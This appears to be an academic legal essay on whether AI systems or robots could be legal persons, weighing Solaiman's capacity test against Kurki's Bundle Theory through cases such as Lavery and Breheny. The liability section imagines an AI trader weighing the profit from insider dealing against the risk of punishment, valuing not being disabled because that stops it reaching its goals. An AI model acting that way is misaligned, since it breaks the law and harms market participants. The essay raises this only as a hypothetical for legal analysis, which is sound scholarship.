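Solaiman's capacity test relies heavily on *Lavery*, where the chimpanzee lost because it could not bear legal duties. Chesterman calls this a "curious basis" for dismissing the case. Infants and people in a coma cannot bear duties either, yet the law treats them as persons. The appeal court in the 2017 *Lavery* case replied that these people "are still human beings, members of the human community". Chesterman finds this reply circular. He does not cite Solaiman on this point.

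In *Nonhuman Rights Project v Breheny* (2022), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, voted five to two to refuse habeas corpus to Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. The majority repeated that animals cannot bear legal duties, but it also reasoned that the writ protects human beings because they are human, whatever an animal's intelligence or autonomy. The ruling supports Solaiman's conclusion more than it supports the capacity test, since the same court would presumably refuse a robot habeas corpus even if it performed every duty perfectly.

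Solaiman can answer the infants objection by noting that the article excludes human beings from the inquiry, so the test would apply only to non-human candidates, which is consistent with *Breheny*. But Solaiman would need a separate reason for requiring of a robot what the law does not require of a baby, and he does not give one in the article.

Kurki explains the infant's position differently. In *Legal Personhood*, he separates passive legal persons, who have rights that others look after for them, from active ones, who run their own affairs and answer for what they do. He classes infants as purely passive. They can own property, directly in many civil-law countries and through a trust in many common-law ones, and property often brings duties such as an annual tax. Some lawyers would say the infant owes the tax, but Kurki replies that nobody expects the infant to do anything about it,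 because that is the guardian's job. He calls such obligations "proxy duties". On this account, only active persons need to be able to bear duties.

Solaiman could adopt part of this explanation. The guardian supplies what the infant lacks, much as directors do for a company or a manager does for an idol. This answer covers babies and coma patients without making an exception for humans, but it raises the question of why a robot could not have a guardian.

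### Two meanings of "capable"

Solaiman treats "capable of rights and duties" as a description of what an entity can do. According to *Legal Personhood*, however, the "capacity for rights" is usually a legal status, which means that the legal system treats someone as a potential holder of rights. In civil-law countries, even infants have it. If the courts Solaiman quotes used the phrase in this sense, a robot's lack of capacity would show only that the law has not yet given it the status, not that the robot is unfit to receive it.

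Even if the phrase refers to abilities, the result depends on what a right is. On the will theory, the holder of a right can make legally enforceable choices about another person's duty. On the interest theory, a right belongs to someone whose interests the duty serves. If Maria owes Ali money, he has a right on both theories, because he can demand or waive the payment and because receiving it is good for him. The theories differ on infants and animals, which have interests but cannot make such choices.

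Solaiman's requirement of awareness and choice fits the will theory. Kurki prefers the interest theory, under which a baby can hold rights without knowing about them. Solaiman could accept this theory and still exclude a machine that has no interests of its own. But the chimpanzees would then have a stronger claim to rights, and Solaiman could not so easily use them to prove that robots must fail the test.

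### The Bundle Theory

Kurki mainly disagrees with Solaiman's definition of a legal person. It is a strict version of what Kurki calls the Orthodox View, a family of theories on which a legal person is whoever holds, or can hold, rights or duties. Solaiman's version requires the capability for both.

Kurki argues that these theories classify too many things as persons. Animal welfare laws arguably give animals rights under the interest theory, and slaves in the American South could appeal against criminal convictions, yet lawyers class both as non-persons. A law against cruelty to household robots would raise the same problem if the robots could feel pain. Kurki challenges the capacity version by imagining a woman who can own property and make contracts, but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequences. It would be strange to call her a legal person merely because she can hold private-law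 rights.

His alternative, the Bundle Theory, treats legal personhood as a collection of separable elements, much as many theorists treat ownership. The passive elements include protection of life and liberty, the ability to own property, immunity from being owned, and standing in court. The active elements are the power to manage one's legal affairs and legal responsibility for one's conduct. A legal person can lack some elements, but the central cases, adults and companies, have all or nearly all of them.

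A Virginia statute shows the difference between the two approaches. It gives small delivery robots on pavements "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Taken literally, this makes them persons on the Orthodox View. Kurki doubts the literal reading, since the same code also refers to the rights of electric bicycles. He argues that even if the robots had these rights, they would lack almost everything else in the bundle. For example, a driver who crushed one would presumably have to compensate its owner, not the robot.

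Solaiman's definition has the advantage of simplicity. Kurki admits that his own theory has unclear boundaries and has to explain how a legal person differs from a mere holder of rights. As a compromise, he suggests calling anything with rights or duties a "legal subject" and reserving "legal person" for entities with a more substantial status. Solaiman's definition might then still work as an account of legal subjects. *Legal Personhood* cites Solaiman's article in a "see also" footnote to this compromise but does not discuss his argument.

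Judges do need a yes or a no, as Solaiman could also object, but they usually have to decide something narrower than whether an entity is a person, such as whether it can sue or own a bank account. The Bundle Theory allows a definite answer to each of these questions.

### When could an AI hold part of the bundle?

In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), a chapter that does not cite Solaiman, Kurki applies the theory to machines. He asks what would have to be true for AI systems to be persons, without arguing that they should be. On his account, only an AI of "ultimate value", one that matters for its own sake, could hold a purely passive status like an infant's. Any other AI would have to qualify through what it can do.

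For commercial purposes, Kurki requires an AI to be able to perform like a human in the relevant dealings, whether or not it experiences anything. Contracting with it makes sense if its business partners can rely on it to adjust its behaviour to a contract it has signed. This conflicts with Solaiman's requirement of awareness, unless awareness means only reliably responding to rights and duties.

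Kurki takes a similar approach to liability. He imagines an AI trader that compares the likely profit from insider dealing with the risk of punishment, so a penalty makes the crime less attractive. A fine would work only if the AI owned property. A threat to disable the AI could work even if it had no property or instinct for self-preservation, because it cannot achieve its goals once disabled.

Solaiman would probably answer that the law should deter the people who set those goals. Kurki agrees that programmers and owners can also be liable, but notes that they cannot always predict what a learning system will do. His argument shows that punishing a sufficiently capable AI could make sense, but not that it would protect victims better than holding the AI's makers liable.

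A commercial AI would also need assets and debts separate from its owner's. When a bank uses software to trade shares, the trades belong to the bank and the software is only a tool. If the bank set up a subsidiary and let an AI run it, the assets would be partly separate, but the bank could end the arrangement at any time. Kurki compares this to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave manage and could take back. He does not consider the AI a legal person in either case.

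Kurki does accept one scenario, from the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern. Someone founds a limited liability company, places it under the control of an AI and then withdraws, leaving no members. A uniform American statute lets such a company survive for up to ninety days without members, and Bayern argues that the founder can waive this limit. Kurki concludes that, if Bayern is right, the AI would become a legal person through ordinary company law.

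This scenario threatens Solaiman's composition argument, because the company would no longer be made up of humans. But the scenario's legal basis is doubtful. Chesterman calls Bayern's reading of the law "somewhat tortured", and Kurki takes no position on whether it is correct. Solaiman could add that the ninety-day rule exists for emergencies such as the death of a sole owner, which suggests a company is normally supposed to have people in it.

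### A guardian for a robot

Suppose a legislature gives a delivery robot a guardian, Anna, and requires the owner to put money into an account in the robot's name. The robot knocks down a cyclist, who sues it. Anna hires a lawyer, agrees a settlement and pays it from the account. When a lorry later damages the robot, Anna sues the driver on the robot's behalf. The robot understands none of this, but an idol also understands nothing when its manager goes to court for it.

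The composition argument does not exclude Anna's robot, because she is not part of the robot, just as an idol's manager is not part of the idol. Solaiman would therefore have to find another difference between the robot and an idol, or stop counting idols as persons.

A better distinction is that an idol does nothing by itself, whereas a robot can act on its own. An idol's manager makes the decisions that create its obligations, but the robot hit the cyclist without any decision by Anna. She can speak for it afterwards, but she supplied no awareness or choice when it acted. Infants also act without asking their guardians, and the law does not hold the infants responsible. Guardianship is therefore a good model for giving a robot rights or property, but a poor one for making it responsible for accidents, the purpose for which the European Parliament considered electronic persons.

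This reply does not cover a robot that merely owns property through a guardian. Solaiman could call this arrangement pointless, but could not easily call it impossible while accepting idols as legal persons.

Kurki avoids the difficulty by denying that idols are legal persons, whatever a court or legislature declares. He thinks they have no ultimate value and cannot hold the relevant kind of rights, so the rights and duties really belong to the administrator. The Finnish legal theorist Raimo Siltala, by contrast, thinks a river or a rock could be a legal person if the law appointed a spokesman for it, as priests speak for a sacred object. Kurki replies that priests may sincerely believe they are interpreting a rock's will, but an outside observer need not agree that the rock has one.

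Kurki's view also limits what a legislature can do. Solaiman lets any statute on personality override the test, but Kurki thinks some such statutes would fail, and asks what it could mean to grant personhood to a particular sip of coffee. If Solaiman adopted Kurki's view, idols would no longer be a problem for the composition argument, but the article would lose one of its main examples of a non-human person and would have to explain why courts that recognise idols are mistaken.

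Kurki's theory implies that an idol cannot be a person, but an AI without ultimate value might be one because it can do the administrator's job. In his example, an AI runs a foundation that exists to preserve an old manuscript. The AI could hold rights in that role, but would lose them when a newer system replaced it. It would be acting for something else, as Anna does and as the AI trustee that Solum imagined would.

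### Do courts apply a single test?

Solaiman writes that the capability of rights and duties is the "sole attribute" courts consider. But under a US federal statute, "person" includes companies and associations unless the context indicates otherwise, so an association can be a person under one law but not another. In *Rowland v California Men's Colony* (1993), an association of prisoners wanted to sue without paying court fees in advance. The Supreme Court decided, without needing a general theory of what the association was capable of, that "person" in the relevant statute meant only individuals.

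Solaiman's test applies only where no statute settles the matter, so *Rowland* does not refute it. But *Rowland* shows how much that qualification leaves out. Where statutes are silent, courts may ask whether an entity can sue, own property or make contracts. These are largely the powers that legal personality is supposed to confer, so the reasoning can become circular. Kurki describes the same problem more generally in *Legal Personhood*, arguing that on most definitions, calling something a legal person summarises the rights and duties it already has and gives no independent reason for granting them.

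The case law gives more support to the composition argument. In *Burwell v Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court explained that the law extends rights to companies to protect the people associated with them. This is close to Solaiman's account of why companies are persons, and it gives an American court a reason to treat an AI differently. But it supports Solaiman's argument about the people behind an entity, not the claim that the entity's own awareness and choice determine whether it is a legal person.

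### Partial status and more capable machines

Kurki also rejects the strict division between persons and things that Solaiman takes from *Stanley*. Medieval outlaws lost their rights, but nobody could own them, so they were neither persons nor things. Slaves in the American South were property, yet they could be defendants in criminal trials.

Children show how a status can grow in stages. Under Finnish law, nobody can change the religious affiliation of a child aged 12 or over without the child's written consent. From 15, children can join or leave a religious community themselves if their guardians agree, and adults need nobody's permission. Kurki uses similar stages to describe the possible status of an AI, along three dimensions that can vary separately:

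| Dimension | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rights and debts | The AI has none of its own | Partly separate, and revocable | Completely separate and irrevocable |
| Power to make transactions | The AI's acts count as its owner's | Someone else can cancel them | The AI acts independently |
| Responsibility for harm | The owner answers for everything | The AI answers in some cases | The AI answers in nearly all cases |

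For example, a legislature could let an AI make contracts that its owner may cancel, while leaving the owner responsible for all harm. This arrangement does not clearly fit either of Solaiman's two categories. Solaiman could reply that the owner is still the only real person involved, and Kurki would probably agree about the lowest levels. They would disagree about the highest levels, where an AI controls its own assets and nobody can overrule it.

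Solaiman's test might also produce a different result today. Solaiman described robots as products with "limited self-control as programmed to date". AI agents now write software, operate other programs and complete long tasks whose individual steps nobody programmed. They can also explain what a contract requires and what happens to someone who breaks it. It is unclear whether this makes them aware of their duties in Solaiman's sense, because Solaiman never says whether awareness requires conscious experience or only the ability to understand and follow a rule. If it requires experience, the test depends on an unsettled question about machine consciousness. If the ability is enough, some machines may already meet part of the test, although they still have no property to pay for harm they cause.
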